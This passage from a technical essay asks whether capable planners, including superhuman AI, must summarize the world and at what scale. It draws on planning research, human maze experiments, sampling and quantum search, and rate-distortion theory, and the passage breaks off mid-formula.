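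An abstract plan may also be impossible to complete, for example because no ferry runs in winter. The planner then has to try another abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract plan without revising it. They call this a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet.

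They therefore model the chance that the planner can fill in a given abstract plan as a probability p. Suppose p is 1 per cent and each attempt takes the full 4,000 sequences. The planner then needs 100 attempts on average, or 400,000 sequences, still far below 10^12. But failures compound over several levels. If the chance of success is one-half at each of ten levels and the planner starts again from the top after every failure, it needs about 1,000 attempts (author's arithmetic).

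In Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two planning programs, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be filled in. Otherwise, it sometimes made planning slower than using no abstraction. They derived a test that uses the descriptions of a problem's actions and can confirm that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property, meaning that every abstract plan can be filled in if the problem is solvable. They also wrote a program, Highpoint, that improves automatically generated hierarchies by trying them out first.

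Intermediate goals therefore help when the parts of the world interact weakly enough for a planner to handle them separately. The strength of those interactions is a property of the problem, so more computing power does not change it.

### Deriving the grain from a budget

When a problem allows summaries, a planner still has to decide how much detail to keep. In *Q-Search Trees*, Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2019) calculate this for a robot that has to simplify a map. They use a quadtree, which divides a square map into four smaller squares and can divide any of those into four again, down to single cells. An undivided square merges all the cells inside it.

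The best simplified map is the one with the highest score on

I(T;Y) − (1/β) × I(T;X)

X is a cell picked at random from the detailed map, T is the square that contains it on the simplified map, and Y is what the robot needs to know, such as whether the cell is blocked. I(T;Y) is the number of bits of information that T provides about Y. I(T;X) is the number of bits that T provides about X, and it rises as the simplified map gets finer. The parameter β represents the robot's resources, and a higher β favours a more detailed map.

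If all cells are equally likely, dividing a square into four adds two bits of detail about location. The division is worthwhile when it reveals more than 2/β bits about obstacles. Consider three squares (author's arithmetic):

- Two quarters are blocked and two are free. Dividing the square reveals one bit, so it is worthwhile when β is above 2.
- The quarters have chances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 of being blocked. Dividing the square reveals only about 0.015 bits, so β has to be above about 138.
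- The whole square is free. Dividing it reveals nothing, so it stays whole at any β.

A planner that considers only one division at a time can stop dividing the map too early. If blocked and free cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the first division into quarters gives it no new information, because every quarter is half blocked, just like the whole map. Further divisions eventually separate the blocked cells from the free ones, so the planner has to count their benefit when it decides whether to make the first.

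A simplified map can be small without losing any relevant detail. On a map of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with a diagonal wall one cell thick, a quadtree needs 3,070 squares to show exactly which of the roughly one million cells are blocked (author's arithmetic). Even a robot with unlimited resources would have no reason to divide the empty areas further. More resources would therefore make the map finer only where the extra detail reveals something the robot needs to know.

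The method's designer has to decide what is relevant to the task and what shapes the summary's regions can take. The quadtree, for example, allows only squares. The formula also doesn't convert memory or energy directly into a value of β. Once the task and shapes are set, the designer might raise β until the map no longer fits in memory, so that the memory limit determines the grain.

### How people simplify mazes

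People also seem to adjust how much detail they keep when they plan. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) proposes that people include a detail only if it improves the plan enough to justify the effort. In the paper's model, a person plans a route using a simplified maze that includes only some of the obstacles. The value of that simplified maze is the plan's utility in the real maze minus one point for each obstacle included. Each step also lowers the plan's utility by one point, so an obstacle is worth including if it saves more than one step.

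In the first experiment, 161 people recruited online each moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues then divided the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. This division matched the division between high and low average awareness fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.52 (author's arithmetic from the reported test).

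To check whether people simply notice the obstacles closest to their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some distant obstacles were important for choosing the route. After each maze, 78 new participants saw two locations and said which one had contained an obstacle. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

Two control groups did no planning. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of markers along the planners' routes. After Ho and colleagues controlled for what both groups remembered, the model still helped to predict what the planners remembered. In a further version, participants had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them, and they tended to reveal the ones that the model included.

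Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors, including ordinary search and distance from the route. When they removed each predictor in turn from a combined analysis, removing their own model reduced accuracy the most or second most on each of the nine measures.

These results are good evidence that people simplify a problem before or while they solve it, at least in small mazes. They also show that the simplification depends on the task, since a different goal in the same maze can make different obstacles important. We can learn less from the experiments about why people divide a scene into objects, because the planner in the model can only include or ignore whole obstacles. It cannot merge halves of two obstacles or choose some less familiar unit.

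Ho and colleagues did not explain how people find a good simplification. To calculate the model's predictions, they solved each maze with every possible subset of its seven obstacles, 128 in all, which is far more work than solving it once with all seven.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that needs less computation. Their model begins simulating what will happen and uses the simulation to decide where to look. When it finds an object that might matter, it adds the object to its representation and continues. The representation includes only a small subset of the objects, yet the model's predictions remain useful. Because the model builds its simplification as it goes, it doesn't need to compare all the possible ones in advance. Chen and colleagues present it as an account of human reasoning,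 so it doesn't show which objects a trained AI system would represent.

### The cost of finding an abstraction

A good abstraction should be easy to find, make planning fast and lead to nearly optimal behaviour. Abel points out that any two of these aims are trivial to achieve together. Leaving every state separate takes no effort and still allows perfect planning, but it saves no time. Merging all states into one is equally easy and makes planning instant, but the plan may be useless. A planner can also solve the whole problem first and then group the states by their best action. The resulting abstraction is small and allows perfect behaviour, but it comes too late to help solve the original problem.

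Achieving all three aims is hard in general. Abel cites a proof by Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour that finding the abstraction that compresses a problem the most is NP-hard. Like the earlier hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and it does not rule out fast methods that find a good abstraction rather than the best one.

Knoblock (1990), in *Learning Abstraction Hierarchies for Problem Solving*, wrote that finding good abstractions is difficult "even for people". His program ALPINE used a simpler criterion that it could check efficiently, rather than searching for a perfect abstraction. The resulting abstractions reduced search on large sets of problems in several domains.

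A planner can also reuse an abstraction across many problems, which spreads out the work of finding it. Jong and Stone, who consider it harder to discover structure than to learn a policy, suggest finding abstractions in easy problems and transferring them to hard ones. The algorithm of Walsh and colleagues solves several small worlds, identifies the variables that matter in any of them, and ignores the rest in a larger world of the same type. They acknowledge that the "daunting" work of discovery makes sense only if the result is useful elsewhere. The transfer can fail if the small worlds are too few or unrepresentative, because a variable that did not matter in any of them may matter in the larger one.

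Suppose that finding a good set of intermediate goals takes as much work as 100 full searches. A planner with a single problem would do better to search directly, but one that can reuse the goals on a thousand similar problems would save about 90 per cent of the work (author's arithmetic). Because abstractions take work to discover, a planner has reason to prefer ones that serve many tasks, even when a special-purpose abstraction would work slightly better on each. It also has reason to prefer abstractions that someone else has already found, because it may be able to learn them from language with far less work than discovering them itself.

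## Whether there are ways around the explosion without summarizing

Summaries save computation on problems that allow them, but premise 4 claims that they are the only general remedy. Bremermann expected to need more than one. *Transcomputational Problems* (2015), a post on the computer-science blog Gödel's Lost Letter, quotes him calling "for refinements, for tricks, for every ingenuity". The post lists four ways past brute force: find a better algorithm, accept an approximate answer, restrict the problem to special cases, or rely on hard cases being rare. If any of these works without treating different states as the same, summaries are not the only general remedy.

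### Sampling possible futures

In 2002 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described a planner that never lists the states of its world. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly chosen next state. From the present state, the planner runs the simulator C times for each of its k actions, and it does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards, valuing each action at the average reward plus the average value of the sampled next states, and each state at the value of its best action. The planner takes the best first action and plans again from the state that results.

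This takes about (kC)^H runs of the simulator, regardless of the number of states. Opinion polls work for the same reason, since the accuracy of an average depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. A panel of 300 unreliable switches has 2^300 states, but the planner needs no more samples for it than for a panel of ten if both offer the same number of actions.

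Sampling removes the explosion in states but not the explosion in plans. The number of simulator runs still grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes 3.2 million runs, ten steps take 10^13 and twenty take 10^26. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward keeps more than 1 per cent of its full value until it is 44 steps away, and looking that far ahead would take about 10^57 runs (author's arithmetic). Kearns, Mansour and Ng's guarantee requires far more than ten samples per action. They also proved that any planner with access to its world only through such a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of runs exponential in the horizon.

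Monte Carlo tree search, which several researchers developed in 2006, spends its samples unevenly. In a board game, each run follows moves that the program has already tried, adds one new move, and plays the rest of the game at random. The result updates the average score of every move along the way. A common version picks the move with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of runs through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 games, and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.82 and B scores 1.19, so the program tries B next, even though B has done worse so far. If B keeps winning half its games, the program goes back to A once B has had 48 tries (author's arithmetic).

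The search tree thus grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere, but there is no useful guarantee of how long the search will take. In 2007 Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed trees in which the best line begins with unpromising moves, and this version can take far longer than exhaustive search to find it.

Neither method has to merge states. The sampling planner treats each state it reaches in full detail and ignores the rest, so it is an exception to premise 4 for short horizons.

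### Exact structure

Some extremely long plans have short descriptions. Solving the Towers of Hanoi with 64 discs takes 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At one move a second, that would take 585 billion years (author's arithmetic). Yet one rule describes every move: to shift a tower of n discs, shift the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and shift the n − 1 on top of it.

The rule discards no detail, and a planner can also find which disc any single move uses without working through the earlier moves. The disc's position, counting from the smallest, is one more than the number of zeros at the end of the move's number in binary. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disc. The trillionth move's number ends in twelve zeros in binary, so it moves the thirteenth-smallest (author's arithmetic).

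This rule still summarizes, because it merges states. While the top three discs are moving, the other 61 can stand in any of 3^61, or about 10^29, arrangements (author's arithmetic), and the rule applies in the same way to all of them. The description of the plan is lossless, but the reasoning that produces it relies on a grouping that happens to lose nothing the plan needs.

Independent parts also allow exact savings. If the 300 switches are divided among 30 rooms, with ten switches each, and each room has its own goal, a planner can solve the rooms one at a time and consider 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 states instead of 2^300. If all the rooms share a fuse that blows when more than 150 lights are on, they are no longer fully independent, but each room affects the others only through how many of its lights are on. The planner can pass that number from room to room as a summary, which also loses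 nothing the task requires (author's example).

Exact structure is rare among all possible cases. Of the 2^300 settings of the panel, fewer than one in 10^29 have a description of 200 bits or less (author's arithmetic). The settings that people and machines produce are much more orderly, but measurements of the physical world always include some noise. The last digits of a thermometer reading are mostly random, and no rule shortens them. A system that uses only lossless descriptions must keep the noise too.

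### Quantum computers

Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm, from 1996, finds one marked item among N in about √N steps. Each item has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the chance of finding that item on measurement. Each step reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. With four items, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the marked item's sign makes its amplitude −1/2 and lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting about 1/4 turns the three unmarked amplitudes into 0 and the marked one into 1, so a measurement is certain to find the marked item.

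For larger N, each step adds about 2/√N to the marked amplitude. Finding one particular setting of 300 switches would take about 10^45 steps instead of up to 2 × 10^90. A given number of steps therefore covers about twice as many switches, and Lloyd's budget for the whole universe would cover roughly 800 switches instead of 398 (author's arithmetic). Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test possibilities one after another.

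Quantum computers would not easily get past Bremermann's points of stagnation either. Suppose that each of n variables has two values and the computer can only look up the score of a given combination. Aaronson proved in his 2004 thesis that even finding a local minimum, a combination where a search can get stuck because no single change improves it, takes at least about 2^(n/4)/n queries in the worst case. For 300 variables that is around 10^20, leaving out a constant factor (author's arithmetic). He also showed that Grover's speed-up still holds when the data are spread out in space and signals between them travel no faster than light.

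Much larger savings are possible when a problem has structure that a quantum algorithm can use. Peter Shor's algorithm factors integers in polynomial time by detecting a repeating pattern in the powers of a number. Aaronson thinks the most important benign use of quantum computers would be simulating quantum physics and chemistry, where ordinary computers run into Kohn's exponential wall. Storing a general state of 200 two-level particles on an ordinary computer takes 2^200 numbers, about 1.6 × 10^60, while a quantum computer can hold it in 200 quantum bits (author's arithmetic). Lloyd showed in 1996 that if each particle interacts with only a few others, the number of steps in the quantum simulation grows polynomially with the number of particles.

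Even for a quantum computer, finding the state of lowest energy, which chemists often want most, probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Measuring 200 quantum bits also returns only 200 ordinary bits and destroys the state, so researchers would have to repeat the simulation many times to estimate a few averages, such as an energy. These averages summarize the state, even though the machine simulates it in full detail.

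### A mathematical surprise

If P = PSPACE, there would be a polynomial-time algorithm for Bylander's planning problem of deciding whether a plan exists. Most theorists doubt that anyone will prove this equality, but confident expectations in this field have recently turned out to be wrong.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the worst cases of 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables, take at least 2^(εn) steps for n variables and some fixed ε greater than zero. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it around 25 years earlier, and hundreds of studies relied on it. Paturi told The Standard in *Shock, vindication, regret* that he was surprised. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, felt vindicated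 but called the refutation "still a theoretical result".

The new running times show why. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the algorithms take

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. If one uses logarithms to base 2 and sets the hidden constant to one, there is no saving at 65,536 variables. At 2^1024 variables, the exponent is still 31 per cent of n (author's arithmetic).

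The hidden constants make matters much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that, even after several improvements, the proven bound for general 3-SAT would overtake the best earlier methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could gain anything on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe can hold at most about 10^122 bits, or 2^405, so nobody could write down a formula of either size (author's arithmetic).

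Most conclusions theorists drew from the hypothesis also hold with small changes. Brunner and colleagues replace the hypothesis with an older conjecture, from 1990, which rules out exponents of n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε above zero. With ε at 0.01, an exponent of 1,000 shrinks only to 933 (author's arithmetic). Their framework transfers lower bounds for many other problems with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. These problems include colouring a map-like network with three colours and finding a round trip through all its points.

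In November 2026 both companies released proofs of a conjecture that there is no fast way to compute the permanent of a matrix, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For a matrix with 100 rows and columns, the permanent is a sum of 100!, or about 10^158, products. The determinant is a sum of the same products, but half of them carry a minus sign. The minus signs allow a computer to find the determinant with about a million operations, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^100, or 10^30 (author's arithmetic). The new proofs would establish that circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute permanents with a polynomial number of operations. The minimum they establish is more than polynomial but less than exponential.

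Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that researchers were still independently examining the 3-SAT claims in late November, and that neither development settles whether P equals NP. So a breakthrough of the required size remains possible in principle. Even P = PSPACE would leave some of the explosion in place, because solving chess generalized to boards of any size and carrying out an exponentially long plan would both still take exponential time.

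*Transcomputational Problems* suggests a stranger way around the explosion. In some possible worlds, producing a case that takes 10^93 bits of processing to solve would itself take 10^93 bits, so nobody would ever encounter one. Cryptography is evidence that our world is different. A laptop can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

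### Good-enough answers

People rarely need a provably perfect answer, and giving up the proof can save an enormous amount of work. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. The number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits (author's arithmetic). By June, other researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01 per cent of the best. They did not prove that his trip was the shortest until May 2004, after computing for the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. Eurasia Review uses the case to argue that route-planning software should report how much improvement might remain.

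Helsgaun's program works on a complete, detailed trip. It removes a few links, reconnects the pieces differently, and keeps the new trip if it is shorter. To save time, it tries only a few promising links from each place. This skips most of the possibilities, but it does not treat different trips as the same. In this case, a search without summaries found the best trip, but proving that it was the best required reasoning about whole groups of trips at once, since nobody could rule them out one by one.

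The method relies on scoring complete solutions quickly. Adding up 24,978 distances takes a fraction of a second, but a thirty-year plan for a company is harder to score because its outcome depends on how everyone else responds.

A superhuman AI will not be able to play provably perfect chess, but Genewein and colleagues argue that this hardly matters if heuristics play extremely well with a tiny fraction of the computation. To show that a task is beyond such a system, one would need a proof that the problem is hard and also has no good approximate solution. The earlier results on partly observed worlds prove both, but such results are rare. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems of interest, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. Premise 4 is uncertain for the same reason, because nobody can list in advance the problems on which a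 clever approximation will beat a summary.

### The machine that stores every conversation

A lookup table avoids summarizing entirely by storing a separate entry for every case. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses such a table to pass the Turing test, a typed conversation with a human judge. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. Block argued that this machine would have no intelligence of its own, and that good conversation therefore cannot prove intelligence.

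Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied in 2007 and 2014 that no such machine could exist. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so the table soon becomes too large to fit in the universe. In the later paper, he added that signals take time to cross a huge table, which further limits how long a test the machine could pass. He concluded that even the longest such test would be too short to be a meaningful Turing test.

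A rough calculation supports his claim. In the 1950s Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English text carries about one bit of information that a reader could not have guessed. If so, the judge has about 2^L plausible ways to type L characters, and the table needs an entry for each. A universe that can hold 10^122 bits would run out of room for the table after about 405 characters, or about two minutes of typing at 40 words a minute (author's arithmetic).

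Block had anticipated the objection and held that his machine only had to be conceivable. That is a fair defence of a claim about what "intelligence" means, but premise 4 is about systems that someone could build. Shieber's reply is decisive for them, so any system that passes a long test must produce its answers from something much smaller than the table.

However, the machine needs a short program, which isn't the same as a coarse summary. A table of all products of two 50-digit numbers would have 10^100 entries. Long multiplication replaces it with a page of instructions and 2,500 single-digit products, and every answer is exact (author's arithmetic). The machine doesn't have to discard any of the conversation either. A judge who types 40 words a minute produces about 14,000 characters in an hour, which fit into 14 kilobytes. The machine can store them all and still respond differently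 to a change in any word.

Shieber's argument thus strongly supports the claim that capable systems must exploit regularities, but only weakly supports the claim that they must discard detail. It also doesn't guarantee that a small enough program exists. *Transcomputational Problems* cites Larry Stockmeyer's result that any circuit able to decide all logical formulas of a certain kind that fit into 640 characters must have more gates than the observable universe has atoms. The post adds that a short program might still handle every formula anyone could actually produce.

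### Whether every rival hides an abstraction

A defender of premise 4 can reply that each of these methods works only because it contains an unlabelled abstraction. There is some evidence for this in strong game programs, which do not rely on random play to judge a position. Genewein and colleagues describe how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, guides its search with networks that suggest moves and estimate who will win. Training then adjusts the networks to match the search results, which makes the next search more efficient. Each estimate of who will win is a single number shared by a huge number of positions.

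A simpler example is the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a knight must visit every square of a chessboard once. *Transcomputational Problems* retells Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's story about his first program, which tried every possible move. Before running it, he realized it would take about 10^25 years. A rule from 1823 usually solves the puzzle at the first attempt: always move to the square with the fewest onward moves. The rule works by reducing each candidate square to a number between zero and eight.

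Stated this broadly, though, the reply can never be wrong. Any system with more possible inputs than outputs gives some of those inputs the same output. An AND gate does this, and so does long multiplication, where the carried digit stands for everything to its right. Even Block's table gives the same answer to many conversations, so we could group them by answer and call the groups its abstraction. If a table with a separate entry for every case counts as summarizing, the claim that capable systems must summarize rules nothing out. Abel opens his thesis by arguing that abstraction is essential to exploring large worlds, learning from delayed rewards and generalizing to new situations. That claim can be tested only if "abstraction" is defined narrowly enough that a successful system could lack it.

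The claim can be tested if an abstraction must be something a system uses, not just a pattern an observer can find in its answers. Consider two machines that judge the 512 positions in nim with three piles of up to seven tokens. The first stores a verdict for each position. The second uses the odd-or-even rule for binary columns to sort the positions into eight groups of 64, and stores one verdict per group. Both always answer correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by playing. But if an experimenter changes one stored verdict, the first machine misjudges one position and the second misjudges 64 (author's example).

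A test for larger systems could build on this difference (author's proposal):

1. Before the experiment, the experimenter names a specific summary and the place inside the system that is supposed to hold it.
2. While the system works on one state, the experimenter replaces the contents of that place with those from another state. If the summary treats the two states as the same, the system's later choices should not change. If it treats them as different, they should change in the way the summary predicts.
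3. The experimenter repeats this with states and goals that played no part in choosing the summary.
4. The same procedure has to fail on a lookup table that gives the same answers.

The method for reading the summary from the system must also be simple and fixed in advance. Otherwise, a complicated enough method could do the summarizing itself and find whatever the experimenter was looking for. Researchers already use these swaps, called interchange interventions, on neural networks. A failed test is evidence only against the summary being tested, since the system might be using another that nobody has thought of.

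The Hanoi rule would pass this test, because rearranging the larger discs would not affect how it moves the smaller ones. Experiments would have to determine whether a learned evaluation passes, since its single-number output is not enough to tell. The sampling planner would fail because it stores complete states, and replacing one panel with another that has the same number of lights on would change which switches it needs to flip. Helsgaun's program would also fail, because replacing one trip with another of equal length would change every later improvement.

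Some methods do get results in enormous spaces of possibilities without summarizing states, so the "only" in premise 4 is too strong. But the computation the sampling planner needs explodes as the horizon lengthens, and Helsgaun's method needs a fast, exact way to score any complete solution. Neither method is enough for long plans whose outcomes are uncertain and slow to score, so the case for summaries is much stronger there than it is in general.

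## What decides the scale of the best summary

Premise 5 is that the best summaries are at human-like scales. A superhuman system could store far more detail than any person, so the premise can be true only if most of the extra detail would not be worth the resources it would use. That depends on how much a system's predictions improve as its descriptions get longer.

### The fewest bits for a given error

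Claude Shannon introduced the ideas behind rate-distortion theory in 1948 and developed them in 1959. The theory gives the fewest bits that keep the average error of a description below a set level. If X is the detailed state and T is the summary, then

R(D) = the smallest I(T;X) of any summary whose average error is at most D

As with the quadtree maps, I(T;X) is the number of bits that T provides about X. The theory applies only after someone chooses how to measure the error. A weather forecaster might measure it in degrees, and a doctor might count wrong diagnoses.

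The same curve gives the lowest possible error for each number of bits. More bits never raise that error, but the curve's shape varies by subject and determines whether a system with more bits available changes the level of detail in its summary.

In a hypothetical world, objects fall into 1,000 equally common clusters, each with 10^9 equally common variants (author's example). Naming an object's cluster takes about 10 bits, and naming its variant takes about 30 more. With no information about an object, a system predicts its behaviour with an error of 100 points. Given the cluster, the error falls to 1 point, and given the variant as well, it falls to zero.

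Memory that holds details of one object cannot hold details of another, so suppose each recorded bit carries a fixed penalty, measured in points of error. The system can record nothing, the cluster alone or the exact variant, and it picks the option with the lowest total of error and penalties. The cluster is worth recording if the penalty is below 9.9 points per bit (99/10), while the variant is worth recording only if it is below 0.033 points (1/30). The system therefore records the cluster alone across a 300-fold range of penalties. If knowing the variant improved predictions by only a thousandth of a point, the range would be about 300,000-fold.

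In a smooth world, by contrast, the system records a single quantity that follows a bell curve, and the error is the average squared distance from the true value. Each further bit cuts the error to a quarter, however many bits the system has already used. In the table, both worlds start with an error of 100 points (author's arithmetic).

| Price of a bit, in points of error | Bits per object, clustered world | Bits per object, smooth world |
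|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 0.005 | 40 | 7.4 |

In the smooth world, a system with more resources uses a steadily finer grain, adding about 1.7 bits for each tenfold drop in the penalty per bit. In the clustered world, systems with very different resources use the same grain until one has enough to add all 30 extra bits at once.

In the clustered world, the error falls steeply as bits are added, until the curve reaches a sharp corner and stays almost flat for a long stretch. Further corners may follow, but after each one an added bit reduces the error by less than it did before. The curve cannot be a regular staircase, because a system can describe some objects finely and others coarsely and so achieve any average between two points on the curve. No stretch can therefore be steeper than the one before it.

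How much detail is useful in a description of air depends on the question. A litre of air in a sealed bottle contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume, are enough to predict its pressure to within random fluctuations of roughly six parts in a trillion. A full record of the molecules, at 200 bits each, would take 5 × 10^24 bits and could improve the prediction by no more than that (author's arithmetic). The description can grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude with almost no gain in accuracy, so any system that predicts the pressure has reason to stop at those few numbers.

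Moving air in the atmosphere has no such corner at the scale of storms. In the standard description of turbulence, eddies half the size carry about 63 per cent as much energy, and this pattern continues down to eddies of around a millimetre. A weather model therefore gains something from every refinement of its grid, and the flow has no natural grid spacing. There is a wide gap only below a millimetre, where friction smooths the flow and single molecules do not yet matter. A forecaster with more computing power thus has good reason to use units finer than storms, even though storms are a standard example of a human-like category. It might still use the category "storm" to warn people.

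### The limits of experience

The price of detail also includes the experience needed to learn what the detail means. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, calls this the recurrence problem. A system that learns what follows a state by counting past cases must meet the state more than once. If it makes n observations of N equally likely states, the chance that any state comes up twice is about

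1 − e^(−n²/2N)

The clustered world has 10^12 variants. After a million observations, a system has seen each cluster about 1,000 times, but the chance that it has seen any variant twice is 39 per cent (author's arithmetic). Faster hardware does not help, because the system needs more observations.

This pressure towards coarse summaries is weaker for systems that can generalize. A system that measures the height of every tree does not need to see two trees of exactly the same height, because it can fit a curve through the cases it has seen. The lack of exact repeats is a severe problem only when neighbouring variants share nothing the system could use.

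### Reasons to expect shared scales

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon offered a reason to expect corners in the curve. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. In the short run each group behaves almost independently, and in the long run it responds to the other groups only through their totals or averages.

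Simon illustrated this with a building whose well-insulated rooms are each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose there are ten rooms with 100 cubicles each, and temperature differences shrink by a factor of e every hour within a room and every 100 hours between rooms. After a day, two cubicles in the same room that started 10 degrees apart will differ by less than a billionth of a degree, while two rooms that started 10 degrees apart will still differ by 7.9 degrees. Ten room temperatures therefore predict tomorrow's temperatures almost as well as 1,000 cubicle temperatures (author's example).

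The best scale depends on how far ahead the system is predicting. After ten minutes, the two cubicles still differ by 8.5 degrees, so a short forecast needs all 1,000 numbers. After 30 days, even the rooms differ by less than a hundredth of a degree, so a single number describes the building.

Simon also explained why such systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them, while the other adds the parts one by one. Any interruption makes an unfinished assembly fall apart. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each part, the second watchmaker takes about 2,000 times as long to finish a watch (author's arithmetic). Simon argued that evolution likewise builds complex things much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

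He also warned that if some important complex systems lack this structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them. This weakens the case for shared scales, because the systems that people describe well are a biased sample, and a mind with a larger budget might do well where human summaries fail.

Building on Simon's work, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1994) describes levels of organization in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* as families of things that are usually similar in size and interact mainly with one another. People deal with other people, tables and computers, and seldom directly with cells or memory chips. Most explanations of how a thing behaves, and most ways of influencing it, therefore involve other things at its level. Wimsatt considers such levels a real feature of the world, and almost certainly of any world that intelligent beings could inhabit or understand.

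In 1976 he had sketched levels as peaks on a graph of regularity against size. He conjectured that in our world, regularity is very high for single atoms and falls off at slightly larger and smaller sizes, and that the peaks become lower and broader at larger scales. If this is right, shared concepts are more likely for atoms and molecules than for ecosystems or economies.

Many peaks also lie at scales below everyday life. A richer system might jump from the level of organs to the level of molecules, and both would be good places to stop. People might still be able to follow it, because they have reached some of those levels themselves. Wimsatt observes that a few interactions cross between levels, and that people have looked for these and used them to study and control what happens at other scales.

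Some systems don't divide neatly into levels because their causes are too densely connected. Wimsatt calls these "causal thickets" and thinks they make up at least part of much of psychology and the social sciences. A price or a social class may therefore be a rough human summary of a thicket, with no corner in the curve that would lead other systems to choose the same summary.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so much more intelligent than people that they can predict human behaviour from physics alone, without any notion of belief or desire. They could foresee every movement by which a stockbroker orders shares. But they would miss that the broker could have placed the same order with different movements, such as making a phone call instead of writing a letter, and that the market would have reacted in the same way. Dennett held that these Martians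 would be overlooking a pattern that really exists.

Dennett's example suggests that, for a system with limited computing power, detail beyond a short description soon adds much less predictive value. "She wants to buy 500 shares" takes few bits and predicts a great deal, while the broker's exact finger movements take many bits and add almost nothing about the market. The Martians can ignore the pattern only because Dennett gives them unlimited computing power. He later accepted, in *Real Patterns* (1991), that two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour and predict it about equally well, each with its own errors. A Martian with limited computing power would therefore need some short description of the broker, but not necessarily the human one.

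### Natural abstractions and the cost of avoiding them

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has generalized the idea of shared scales in his natural abstraction hypothesis. He says an abstraction usually summarizes the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away". A power station responds to how many lights are on in a house, not which ones (author's example). According to the hypothesis, such summaries are small compared with the systems they describe, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

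*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike. A commenter defending the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that a capable system could in principle avoid the natural abstractions, but only with enormous resources. It might need exponentially more computation to simulate the world at the quantum level, or exponentially more training.

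This is a strong argument against the view that a superhuman system could do without summaries. It is a much weaker argument against the possibility of foreign summaries. A system that avoids human concepts does not need quantum simulation, since it could use another coarse description that takes just as little computation, as with the three summaries of the switch panel.

The defender therefore needs the reply's further claim that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, not a continuous range, and that more capable and general systems use more of the set. In rate-distortion theory, this means that the curve has sharp corners and that different systems face roughly the same ones. The sealed bottle fits this description and turbulent air does not, so the hypothesis may be true of some subjects but not others.

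A higher-level description remains useful where it holds, even after we find a lower-level one. Engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges, although general relativity is more accurate and they have ample computing power. A system might work out the chemistry of a single enzyme and still represent a patient as a person when it arranges an appointment.

### Li's case for finer grain

Li, a researcher at ByteDance, expects a larger energy budget to lead to finer grain. In this account, a mind can take a step from one state s to the next state s′ as a single thought only if the rule for the step is short enough. The limit, which Li names the semantic constant, is

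B ≈ P × Δt / (kT ln 2)

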